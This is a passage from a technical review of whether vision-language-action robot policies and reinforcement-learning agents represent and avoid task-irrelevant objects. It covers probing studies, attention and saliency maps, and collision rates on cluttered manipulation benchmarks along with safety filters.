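The researchers looked for effects of the new instruction at several stages between the text input and the arm's movements. They first replaced the instruction with a random sentence. This reduced the success rate of π0.5, one of the VLAs, from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks where the same scene can call for different actions. On LIBERO-Object, where each scene has its own target, the success rate fell only from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the policy could often complete the task using the scene alone.

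Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their much smaller policy. It succeeded in 95.8% of trials on LIBERO-Goal with instructions and 9.2% without them. On another benchmark, where the scene already made the task clear, removing the instruction slightly improved success. These results suggest that a policy trained by imitation learns to use language only where the demonstrations make it necessary. The arm may therefore have kept going to the old object because the training data encouraged it to ignore the instruction.

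The linear probes of Jiang and colleagues identified the new target almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, but they read the average activity over the words of the instruction. If the instruction contains the word "milk", activity at that word's position will reveal it, so a probe might succeed even without camera input. The probes therefore show that the network still represented the word after fine-tuning, but not that it had connected the word to a carton on the table.

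Jiang and colleagues also used an "action lens". A policy normally converts only its last layer's activity into movements. The lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough prediction of the movement at each layer. The researchers kept the images and the robot's state fixed and measured how far each new instruction shifted these predictions. Naming an object that was not in the scene shifted them least, naming another visible object shifted them more, and a random sentence shifted them most. The new target therefore had some influence on the processing that produces the arm's movements. However, the analysis measured only the size of the shift, not whether it pointed towards the new object, and it used one successful run per model.

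Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributed to the layers that generate movement, by adding up the signals these layers received from each kind of input. In π0.5, the instruction's share was between 25.6% and 27.9% on LIBERO, but 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on a two-armed benchmark. They make no causal claim from these shares, and a small share is weak evidence of a small effect, because a faint signal can determine which of two objects is chosen.

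Their last analysis may explain how information can survive and lose its influence. They broke the activity at the instruction's words into 12 recurring patterns and asked what determined the strength of each. Let $R^2_{ST}$ be the share of a pattern's variation that scene and target explain together, and $R^2_S$ and $R^2_T$ the shares that each explains alone. The part that only the target can explain, and the part that only the scene can explain, are

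$$U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_S\qquad\text{and}\qquad U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_T$$

After fine-tuning, $U_{\text{target}}$ fell and $U_{\text{scene}}$ rose for all 12 patterns in every analysed layer from the second onwards. The target accounted for less of the variation, although a probe could still decode it. Later layers that respond mainly to the larger differences would then depend mainly on the scene.

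Kachaev and colleagues also asked several models about a cup, a bottle or a knife, and plotted the models' activity for each word in two dimensions. The three objects formed separate clusters in ordinary vision-language models but overlapped in OpenVLA, which the researchers call a collapse of the representation. In similar plots for π0.5, the objects were no longer clearly grouped in the middle layers after fine-tuning, yet probes could still identify the object almost perfectly. The overlap in OpenVLA could therefore mean that information about the objects became less prominent without being lost.

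Two of the four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had also learned to predict future camera images, and they failed in the same way. Learning to predict images can give a network more information about a scene, as it did for Das and colleagues' exploring agent, but it does not by itself make the network act on the instruction.

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, ran an even simpler test. They put a single object, such as a bottle of ketchup, on a table and asked the robot for something else, such as mustard. The robot should have done nothing, but three VLAs often picked up the object anyway, in many cases in more than 75% of trials.

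Vo and colleagues attribute the failure to a gradual weakening of the link between words and images. They also point out that a policy can learn to grasp whatever it sees if its demonstrations never include a request for an absent object. This could happen without any weakening of the link, and because they report only behaviour for this test, the results don't favour either explanation.

### Reading the robot's body and the objects it moves

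In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the activity of four VLAs. The probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00, and its orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.99. The probes predicted the next movement less accurately, partly because people demonstrate different movements even in similar situations.

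Some of these models receive readings from the arm's own sensors, so a probe should be able to find the hand's position. OpenVLA receives only a camera image and the instruction, and its score shows that a VLA can work out the hand's position from the image. All 14 quantities that the researchers probed in this way describe the robot or its commands, and none describes another object.

The researchers came closer to probing for other objects when they tried to change the robot's behaviour. In one test, π0.5 had to put either a banana or a metal fork in a blender. From 50 recorded attempts, the researchers fitted a probe that predicted which one the robot would pick up. They then changed the network's activity by the smallest amount that would make the probe predict "banana". This raised the robot's choice of the banana from 52% to 100% of 50 trials, whereas rewording the instruction lowered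 it to 40%.

The nudge contained no information about where the banana was, so the network must already have had that information for the arm to reach it every time. This is good evidence that a VLA can hold usable information about an object it would not otherwise have chosen. But both objects were candidates for the task, so the result may not extend to a vase that the robot would never pick up.

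Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did probe the positions of objects. Their robot, a version of OpenVLA, had to put a white mug on one plate and then a yellow-and-white mug on another. Linear probes of the layer that feeds its movements gave these results on episodes they had not seen:

| $R^2$ for each direction | White mug | Yellow-and-white mug |
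|---|---|---|
| First horizontal direction | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Second horizontal direction | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Height | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The instruction names both mugs, so neither is irrelevant to the task like the vase. The second mug is more like the next plate, since the robot doesn't need it until it has dealt with the first. The second mug's horizontal position was harder to decode than the first's, which would fit the idea that the network represents its current target more accurately. This evidence is weak because the probes covered whole episodes, including the part where the second mug was the target, and $R^2$ also depends on how much each mug's position varied.

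Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the network's activity could help predict what a movement would do. They paused the simulation at 404 moments and tried 32 short sequences of movements from each one. A probe that combined the network's activity with a description of the movements predicted how far each mug would shift, with an $R^2$ between 0.90 and 0.98. A robot would need this kind of knowledge to foresee hitting a vase. However, the probe did part of the computation itself, by multiplying the two inputs together. The result shows that the activity contains the information such a prediction requires, but not that the network makes the prediction.

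Their steering experiment gives a reason to interpret interventions cautiously. When they pushed the network's activity along the direction that encoded "the white mug is closer to its plate", the mug moved further from the plate in all 20 situations they tried, by a median of 11.3 millimetres over the range of pushes. Pushing along a direction calculated from both the probe and the network's output layers moved the mug 11.9 millimetres closer.

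The backward response could mean that the robot uses the information. If the network's activity indicates that the mug has nearly arrived, the robot has less reason to keep moving it. Jeong and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Alternatively, because certain positions tend to go with certain movements in the training data, the direction in the network's activity for "close to the plate" may overlap with one that drives the arm elsewhere. An intervention on the network's representation of the vase's position can therefore have an effect without showing that the robot uses that position as we would expect.

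### A language model in a grid world

Language-model agents learn about the world from text and receive their goal in the prompt rather than being trained on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through small mazes, choosing one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole maze as a grid of symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the agent.

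The researchers probed the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning. Given a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted what the cell contained. A linear probe was right about 39% of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A small neural network reached 75.7%, its best result on any grid size. Depending on grid size, it found 83–99% of goal cells and 72–100% of agent cells, but a smaller share of wall cells.

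These figures exaggerate how much better the model seems to represent its goal than its surroundings, because of how the probe was trained. A maze has one goal and many walls and open cells, so the researchers repeated the rarer examples until every type was equally common. Suppose a maze has 100 open cells for each goal. After balancing, the probe does best to answer "goal" for any cell with more than about a 1% chance of being the goal. It will then label a whole group of neighbouring cells as the goal and rarely miss the real one. Consistent with this, precision was low for both the goal and the agent, and the probe placed each in several cells around its true position.

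A fairer measure is the distance between the goal and the cell that the probe rates most likely to contain it. That distance averaged less than two steps, even in 15 by 15 grids, so the model does encode roughly where the goal is. Walls have no equivalent measure, and the probe does not distinguish a wall across the route from one in a far corner. The lower recall for walls is therefore only weak evidence that the model poorly represents things irrelevant to its goal.

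The probe's map also leaves out information that the model uses. At every grid size, the model's moves matched the best route through the real maze at least as often as the best route through the decoded one. In 7 by 7 grids, they matched the real maze's best route 97.3% of the time and the decoded maze's 90.1% of the time. If the model had only the information in the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better than the real maze.

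After the model had reasoned about its move, the same probing method recovered the maze with 60% accuracy, down from 75%, and did worse on the goal, the agent and open cells. A different probe, which predicted the next move, improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. The network seems to have lost information about the maze as it settled on an action, though perhaps only at the few positions in the text that the researchers probed, because the maze remains in the prompt and the model can consult it at every later step. A robot that acts on a single camera image cannot look back at something that has left its view.

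Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's move by copying in activity from a maze where the goal or the agent stood elsewhere. Copying one layer at a time never worked in 456 attempts, even at the symbols that described the maze, but copying all layers at once always worked. When both mazes called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 trials, so the procedure was not just disrupting the model. A failed intervention on one layer therefore does not show that a network ignores a fact, because other layers may carry the same information.

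In another test, the researchers put a key in mazes that had no door, where it was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. Pretraining can thus make an agent sensitive to things that its goal doesn't require, which can help or hurt it.

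### How far the evidence supports loss and disuse

Where researchers directly measured whether fine-tuning removes representations, they found a small loss. One model's score for recognising general photographs fell by 2.4 points after fine-tuning. The larger drops on symbols could equally be failures to act on what the network still recognised. Behaviour gives stronger evidence that policies keep representations without using them, because the same policies can fetch an object in one scene and ignore a request for it in another. The probing evidence for this is weaker, because the probe recovered the object's name from the instruction but not its place on the table.

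These studies provide less evidence about training with reward, because the VLAs learned from demonstrations and Arghal and colleagues did not compare their language model before and after any stage of its training. Reward could improve an agent's perception of things it must see correctly to succeed, while doing nothing for its perception of a vase that never affects success.

The evidence still does not include a direct test of the vase. The closest measurements concern a mug that the robot will need later and a banana that it would often have passed over, and in both cases the network held useful information about the object. A VLA very likely holds some information about a vase in plain view. It is much less certain that the vase's position reaches the layers that move the arm, since a policy can fail to act even on an object that its instruction names.

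## What attention and saliency maps show

A probe can detect information about a vase in a network's activity without showing whether the vase affects how the robot's arm moves. Attention and saliency maps seem to show this, because both connect regions of the camera image to the action the network chooses. A map that is bright over the cup and dark over the vase may show that the robot ignores the vase, depending on how researchers compute the map.

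### Two kinds of map

Most VLAs are transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and keep a vector of activity for each one. Every layer has several attention heads, which pass information between positions. To decide what an action position (one where the network works out the movement) should receive, a head compares that position's query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ it can draw on:

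$$a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then outputs $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is a third vector computed from position $j$. An attention map shows the weights $a_j$ for the image patches.

The attention weights add up to one, so more weight on the cup means less weight elsewhere. The weights also leave out the size and content of the value vector $v_j$, which determine what the head passes on. By the middle layers, the patches have exchanged information, so a patch over the cup may carry information about the vase.

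A saliency map measures how much the output changes when the input does. One common method blurs the image $I$ around a location $(i,j)$ and computes

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j))\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the blurred image and $\pi_u$ is the set of scores that the network gives its actions before turning them into probabilities. Jacobian saliency instead takes the derivative of the scores with respect to each pixel. Object saliency paints over a whole object in the background colour and records the change in the predicted value of each action.

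All three measure what the network uses in a particular scene. If the vase is well off to the side, blurring it should not change the agent's movement, even if the network encodes the vase well. So a vase that appears dark on a saliency map is only weak evidence that the network failed to encode it.

### Heads that follow the target

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that only a few attention heads in π0.5 follow the object the arm is about to reach. They ran one episode of each of the four tasks in a simulated task group, and measured each head's average attention to the target while the arm was reaching and to the destination while it was placing the object. A safety filter that used the simulator's true object positions kept the arm clear of obstacles, so that collisions would not distort the scores. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and the researchers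 used it in all their main experiments.

They built a filter called KNOWS around this head. At each step it adds up the head's attention on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that a large object does not score higher just because it covers more patches. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise it treats every object as an obstacle. It then adjusts the arm's movements to keep the hand clear of the obstacles, which reduced collisions in every group of tasks.

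The head's attention also predicted success. In 80 episodes where the filter did not use it, early attention to the target separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for early attention to the destination, which did not matter yet. Park and colleagues conclude that the head is specific to the object named in the instruction. It might instead follow whatever the arm is heading for. Attention to the named object would then be low when the arm headed for the wrong object, and those episodes would fail. Jiang and colleagues' trials, in which π0.5 kept reaching for the old object after the instruction changed, could distinguish these explanations. The filter works under either one, because it only requires information about where the arm is going.

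The researchers' broader claim is that the perception needed for safety is "to a large extent, already latent in the policy". Their experiments support this for the target, for which π0.5 has a strong signal, but do not test whether it encodes obstacles. A separate segmentation network, which they fine-tuned for the task, finds every object in the image, and depth measurements place the objects in space. These two steps take about 28 of the filter's 49 milliseconds per control step, while reading the attention takes 0.8. The filter would therefore have the vase's position even if π0.5 encoded nothing about vases. The researchers also scored heads only for attention to the target and the destination, so they would not have noticed a head that followed obstacles.

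A single attention head may also be unrepresentative of the whole model. In examples from *Action QFormer* (2026), some of a robot policy's attention heads concentrated near the target, while others shifted to irrelevant parts of the image.

### Blocking attention

Blocking a connection is a more direct test than inspecting its attention weights. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked the action positions in two VLAs from attending to the image or to the text, and measured success on four groups of LIBERO tasks. Without direct attention to the image, π0.5 succeeded in 0–4% of trials. Without direct attention to the instruction, it still succeeded in at least 96% of trials on three groups and 39% on the fourth, which has longer tasks.

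More surprisingly, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of trials on one group with direct attention to the image blocked, down from 75.5%. A map of attention from action to image would have been blank in those trials, yet the robot was clearly using what its camera saw. The text positions come after the image in OpenVLA's input, so they had already taken in visual information and could pass it to the action positions. Blocking that route instead reduced success to zero. A vase could likewise influence the arm even if the action positions did not attend to it directly.

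Shi and colleagues also found that about 63% of π0.5's action-to-image attention fell on the robot and the objects in the task. When they hid the target objects, π0.5's average success fell by 76 points if the fill matched the background, 46 points if it was black and 29 points if it was a coarse mosaic. The choice of fill thus changed the objects' apparent importance more than twofold, and it could also affect the results of any other saliency method that hides parts of an image.

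Covering everything except the robot and the task objects lowered performance by 25 points when the cover was black and by 8 when it was a mosaic. The policy was therefore sensitive to something in the rest of the scene, which could have been the bystander objects, the layout of the table, or the unfamiliar black area.

### Agents with a narrow view by design

An attention map is more informative if the network has no other route for visual information. Tang, Nguyen and Ha built such an agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020). It cuts each image into 529 overlapping patches, and its attention layer divides one unit of attention from each patch among all the patches. The agent keeps the ten patches that receive the most attention and passes only their coordinates to a controller with 16 memory units. Ordinary gradient training cannot handle this selection, so the researchers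 used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the network's weights and favours those that earn more reward.

The agent was trained on a car-racing game, then tested without retraining on versions of the game that looked different. The table gives average scores. The world-model agent's controller takes as input a representation that another network learned by reconstructing images.

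| Agent | Original game | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention bottleneck | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, the bottleneck agent averaged 1,125 originally and at least 934 when the researchers made the walls taller, changed the floor or added floating text. The world-model agent's average fell from 959 to under 250 with each change. Tang and colleagues suggest that its representation included details that matter for reconstructing an image but not for playing, and that changes in those details misled the controller. This supports the argument that discarding irrelevant detail can make a policy more robust, although the researchers acknowledge that they chose changes that suit their method.

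The agent failed after other changes. When the researchers added a fake lane beside the real one, it crossed over and drove there. It also failed when they replaced the grass with videos, and scored −58 when they replaced it with random noise. An agent trained from scratch on the noisy version averaged 577, but every patch it chose was noise. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) explains that this agent seems to have located the lane from the number of noise patches on each side. Its attention map would therefore have led a reader to conclude, wrongly, that it ignored the road.

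A later design, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), selects object-like regions instead of fixed patches. In either design, the controller receives almost nothing about a vase the agent does not select. Engineers built this loss of information into the designs, so it is not evidence that reward training causes it in an ordinary network.

### The comparison with inattentional blindness

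Tang and Ha compare their agent to people experiencing inattentional blindness, who miss something in plain sight because they are concentrating on something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video and counted basketball passes while a person in a gorilla suit, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through the game. They missed the gorilla or the woman 46% of the time, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*.

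People who miss the gorilla may still have taken in something about it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this in five experiments with about 25,000 participants. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line also appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. We would expect that score if about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed. In other experiments, people who denied noticing the extra shape also did better than chance, as a group, on questions about its colour and form.

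The participants' brains had therefore encoded some information about the shape, which a direct question could bring out. The bottleneck agent's controller never receives the contents of a discarded patch, so questioning it could not recover them. Inattentional blindness in people is also temporary. Once researchers ask about an unexpected shape, participants start looking for one, so each could provide only one useful trial. The agent's rule for choosing patches, however, stays fixed after training. In these respects, people who miss the gorilla have more in common with a VLA that encodes an object without acting on it than with the bottleneck agent.

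### Saliency compared with human gaze

Saliency maps of game-playing agents suggest that reward training reduces the influence of irrelevant objects. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur-based saliency maps for PPO agents on six Atari games with the gaze of expert players, as predicted by a network trained on eye-tracking data. The average correlation was 0.170 for untrained agents and 0.320 for trained ones, and it rose with the agents' scores. In the paper's examples, objects linked to reward became more salient during training and irrelevant ones became less so.

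The second half of that finding may be partly a result of how the researchers scaled the maps. They made each map add up to one, so an object's share falls when other objects become more salient, even if blurring that object changes the output as much as before.

Human gaze is also an imperfect standard, because players can keep track of things without looking at them. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, agents were mainly sensitive to the ball when trained with a discount factor of 0.9, and to the number of lives left when trained with 0.9999. People rarely look at the number of lives but presumably know it. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there is no ground-truth label for this covert attention.

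Guo and colleagues used the maps to diagnose mistakes by examining the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent's map missed an enemy that the model of human gaze highlighted. The researchers call this bad perception. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, and an agent ran into a ghost that was prominent on its map, which they call bad policy. The Ms. Pac-Man diagnosis is convincing because blurring the ghost changed the agent's output, so information about the ghost was reaching the decision. But the agent in Montezuma's Revenge may have encoded the enemy in earlier layers and then lost or not used that information, and a saliency map cannot rule that out.

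### Testing the explanations that maps suggest

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three such explanations, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. Unlike blurring, most of these edits produce scenes that could plausibly arise in play.

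In Breakout, a gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. An agent's map was bright around such a gap, but this was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim for it. If it had, the bright area should have followed the gap when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, the area faded when they moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. The agent may still have been able to recognise gaps, because a gap's effect on the next move may depend on where it is.

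Atrey and colleagues also tested whether enemies in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, were more salient when near the player, as they appeared to be. Over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. So a vase that is bright on a robot's saliency map does not necessarily show that the network has detected a likely collision.

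The third test is the most relevant to neglect, because it involved a feature the agent should not have needed. Amidar's on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, randomised it or repeatedly reset it to zero. All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early. The agent depended on a number that does not affect the game, perhaps because Amidar is deterministic and the score shows how far along a familiar route the agent is. Goal-directed training can therefore make an agent rely on irrelevant features as well as neglect them.

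The score's saliency stayed much the same under all four changes, although some changes hurt the agent's performance much more than others. The map correctly showed that the agent responded to the score, but gave little indication of how the agent used it.

Researchers have since tried to use saliency maps more systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that had used them quantitatively to draw broader conclusions about agents' attention, and proposed tracking attention throughout training. This makes the maps easier to compare, but testing an explanation based on them still requires changing the scene and observing how the agent responds.

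### Editing a scene and recording the predicted value

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where it had to gather resources, make tools and stay alive. They then edited scenes and recorded how the critic's prediction of future reward changed. Before each test, they worked out from the rules of the game which version of a scene should have the highest value.

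A diamond, for example, is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 moments just before the agent first mined a diamond and made four versions of each: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, two with only one of them, and one with neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The critic also gave a ripe plant a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

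The diamond result alone doesn't prove that the critic had learned the rule. A critic that added one fixed bonus for diamonds and another for pickaxes would produce the same result, although this is less likely here because extra items usually lowered the predicted value. A test with water avoids this problem by comparing water's effect under different conditions. The researchers set the agent's health and thirst to high or low levels and measured how much visible water raised the predicted value. In 82.25% of 9,473 scenes, water raised it most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. Cows, which the agent can eat, gave a similar result for hunger (83.24%).

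Predicted values also helped to explain behaviour that might look like blindness. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and in about 72% of these cases the critic's prediction was negative just before. Losing health reduced the agent's reward but dying in lava did not, so ending the episode could be the better choice. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped, so the first agent's problem was the missing penalty.

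This method is better than a map for testing a specific idea, because each edit has a clear meaning and the result can contradict the prediction. However, Naderi and colleagues tested the critic from a single training run, and the actor may not use the same information. The agent's input was a symbolic description of the scene, so the tests don't measure how well a network picks out objects in an image.

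The method is harder to apply to the vase because every object in these tests affected reward. A vase that carries no penalty and is out of the way should not change the predicted value, so the method would give the same result for a critic that encoded the vase perfectly and one that had never encoded it. Even an object that matters can be hard to detect. Stone is useful and mining it requires a wooden pickaxe, but the critic usually gave a scene with stone a lower value when the agent had the pickaxe. A fuller inventory lowered the critic's estimate of the remaining reward, and this outweighed any increase from being able to mine the stone.

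## Collisions with objects the task does not mention

An agent that neglects objects outside its task could knock them over, like the vase, and a simulator can count such collisions without examining the network. Recent counts for robot policies are high, but they are hard to interpret because a robot can hit an object for reasons unrelated to how well it represents that object.

### One obstacle added to a familiar task

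The objects in LIBERO rarely get in the arm's way, so a policy can score well there without avoiding anything. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, therefore built SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. The instructions, such as to put a bowl on top of a cabinet, do not mention the obstacles. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. A collision does not end the episode, so a robot can knock something over and still succeed.

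Park and colleagues ran π0.5 on these tasks with and without KNOWS, their filter that uses an attention head to find the policy's current target. The table gives percentages of episodes. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without touching any non-target obstacle.

| Task group and obstacle | Success | Collision | Safe success | Success with filter | Collision with filter | Safe success with filter |
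|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, near target | 67.5 | 86.5 | 13.5 | 63.0 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| Spatial, in path | 49.0 | 88.0 | 11.0 | 87.5 | 27.0 | 70.0 |
| Object, near target | 43.0 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 6.5 | 70.5 |
| Object, in path | 69.0 | 72.0 | 25.5 | 79.5 | 17.5 | 69.0 |
| Goal, near target | 51.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 87.0 | 10.0 | 81.0 |
| Goal, in path | 66.0 | 64.5 | 29.0 | 82.5 | 41.0 | 52.0 |
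| Long, near target | 58.5 | 86.0 | 13.5 | 49.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| Long, in path | 47.0 | 83.5 | 14.5 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 24.0 |

Without the filter, π0.5 hit an obstacle in 64.5–95% of episodes and completed the task without a collision in only 5–29%. The ordinary success rate does not show this because it also counts successes that involved a collision. In the Goal tasks with an obstacle near the target, π0.5 succeeded in 102 of 200 episodes but hit the obstacle in 190, and only 10 of its successes were free of collisions.

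Other groups found similar collision rates. When Hu and colleagues tested π0.5, it collided in 82.9% of episodes, close to the 82.3% average of the eight rows above. Another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, collided in 80.5–94.0% of episodes, depending on the task group.

Collision rates vary widely between the scenes behind these averages. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) gives results for single tasks. In one Object task, π0.5 collided in every episode and never completed the task when the obstacle stood near the target. When the obstacle stood in the arm's path instead, π0.5 avoided it in 52% of episodes and completed the task in 72%. The collision rate therefore depends heavily on the obstacle's position.

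### What the filter changes

The filter leaves the policy's weights alone and edits its movements. It encloses the robot's hand and each obstacle in an ellipsoid and tracks the gap $h$ between them. At each step, in simplified form, it solves

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_{t+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

where $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the movement that the policy proposed and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.2, a hand 10 centimetres from the vase could come no closer than 8 centimetres at the next step and 6.4 at the one after. The policy's own movement goes through unchanged whenever it satisfies the constraint.

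Collisions fell in all eight rows, to between 6.5% and 45.5%, and safe success rose to between 24% and 81%. So in most of these scenes, the arm could reach the target by a safer route, and π0.5 could continue the task after the detour. The filter locates the obstacles itself, so its success does not show that π0.5 represented their positions.

The filter's effect is also good evidence that the collisions hurt the robot's own performance. With the filter, success rose from 51% to 87% in the Goal tasks with an obstacle near the target, and from 49% to 87.5% in the Spatial tasks with one in the path. Hu and colleagues saw similar gains with an earlier filter, and attribute some of them to preventing collisions in which the obstacle fell over and hid the target. Many of these obstacles were therefore relevant to the task in the sense used earlier, because avoiding them was part of the best way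 to succeed. An agent that represented the obstacles and aimed only to succeed would often have gone around them.

In the Long tasks, however, the filter reduced success by about 10 points. Hu and colleagues noticed that avoiding a collision can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, and the policy behaves erratically at those heights.

Park and colleagues also tested obstacles that moved during the episode. With no filter, the robot collided in 76% of these episodes on average. A version of the filter that recorded the obstacle's position only at the start reduced this to 71%, while KNOWS, which updates the positions at every step, reduced it to 27%. The robot needed current information about the obstacle as well as a rule for avoiding it.

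### Five policies in clutter

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) placed 1 to 12 extra objects from a set of 61 household items on the table in 6,000 simulated scenes. They left enough room to grasp the target and discarded scenes where the other objects hid more than half of it. The percentages below are for five VLAs. Octo and OpenVLA attempted only the tasks that matched their training data.

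| Policy | Success in the original scenes | Success in clutter | Safe success in clutter | Collision in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 17.3 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 86.7 |
| OpenVLA | 53.3 | 26.2 | 7.0 | 59.0 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 68.4 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 9.3 | 84.0 |
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 10.2 | 87.2 |

The best policy completed about 10% of tasks without touching anything else. For π0 and CogACT, roughly 80% of successes involved a collision. SpatialVLA collided less than either. Rasouli and colleagues think this may reflect its better spatial understanding.

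Any contact with an extra object counts as a collision, so these rates cover several kinds of mistake. In some scenes the robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or a blue can of meat instead of a green can of 7UP. A robot that grasps the screwdriver has responded to it as if it were the target rather than neglected it.

### What does a collision prove?

If a robot hits a vase, the collision record does not show why. Training may not have penalised the collision, or the demonstrations may never have included anything to steer around. The vase may have made the scene unfamiliar, so that the policy reverted to a memorised movement. The policy may have wrongly estimated the vase's distance or the width of the robot's arm. Or the network may never have represented the vase.

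Some collisions happen even when the robot's controller has the obstacle's exact position. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, gave Hu and colleagues' filter the true position of every obstacle in three simulated tasks, each with static and moving versions. They tuned the filter separately for each of the six settings, and the robot still collided in 16–45% of episodes. With Park and colleagues' fixed-position filter, which also used the true position, the robot collided in 4–36% of episodes with static obstacles.

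Some collisions happen because Park and colleagues' filters protect the robot's hand but not its elbow or upper arm. When Zou and colleagues extended Hu and colleagues' filter to more of the arm, collision rates in a cube-stacking task fell from 45% to 38% with static obstacles and from 22% to 16% with moving ones. The rates barely changed in the other two tasks.

A low collision rate does not prove good perception, because a robot that gets little done has few chances to hit anything. Zou and colleagues trained one safety controller without access to the VLA's intended path. In a cube-picking task with moving obstacles, it collided in only 1.6% of episodes but never completed the task.

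### Demonstrations that never go around anything

Missing detours in the demonstrations are a likely cause of many SafeLIBERO collisions, because π0.5 had trained on LIBERO data in which objects rarely got in the way. Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, give a formula that makes the problem precise. Let $A$ be the demonstrator's action, $Z$ a piece of information such as the vase's position, and $X$ everything else the policy observes. The most that a cloned policy can reduce its training loss by using $Z$ is

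$$H(A\mid X)-H(A\mid X,Z)=I(A;Z\mid X)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the action. If no demonstrator ever moved differently because of a vase, this is zero. It can also be tiny when the demonstrations do include detours. Suppose that in one step out of a hundred the demonstrator has to choose left or right, each equally often, and only the vase's position reveals which. Using that position then saves an average of 0.01 bits per step. Once the detour has begun, the robot can often predict the next action from the direction in which it is already moving.

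Vierling and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated warehouse robot. Forklifts blocked some of the aisles, and ceiling cameras showed which ones before the robot could see the forklifts. The robot's goal was a location, so the forklifts were not part of it, but they determined the best route. Adding the ceiling images raised the policy's success rate only from 73.6% to 77.8%, even though the researchers had increased the share of decisive moments in the training data from about 10% to 47%.

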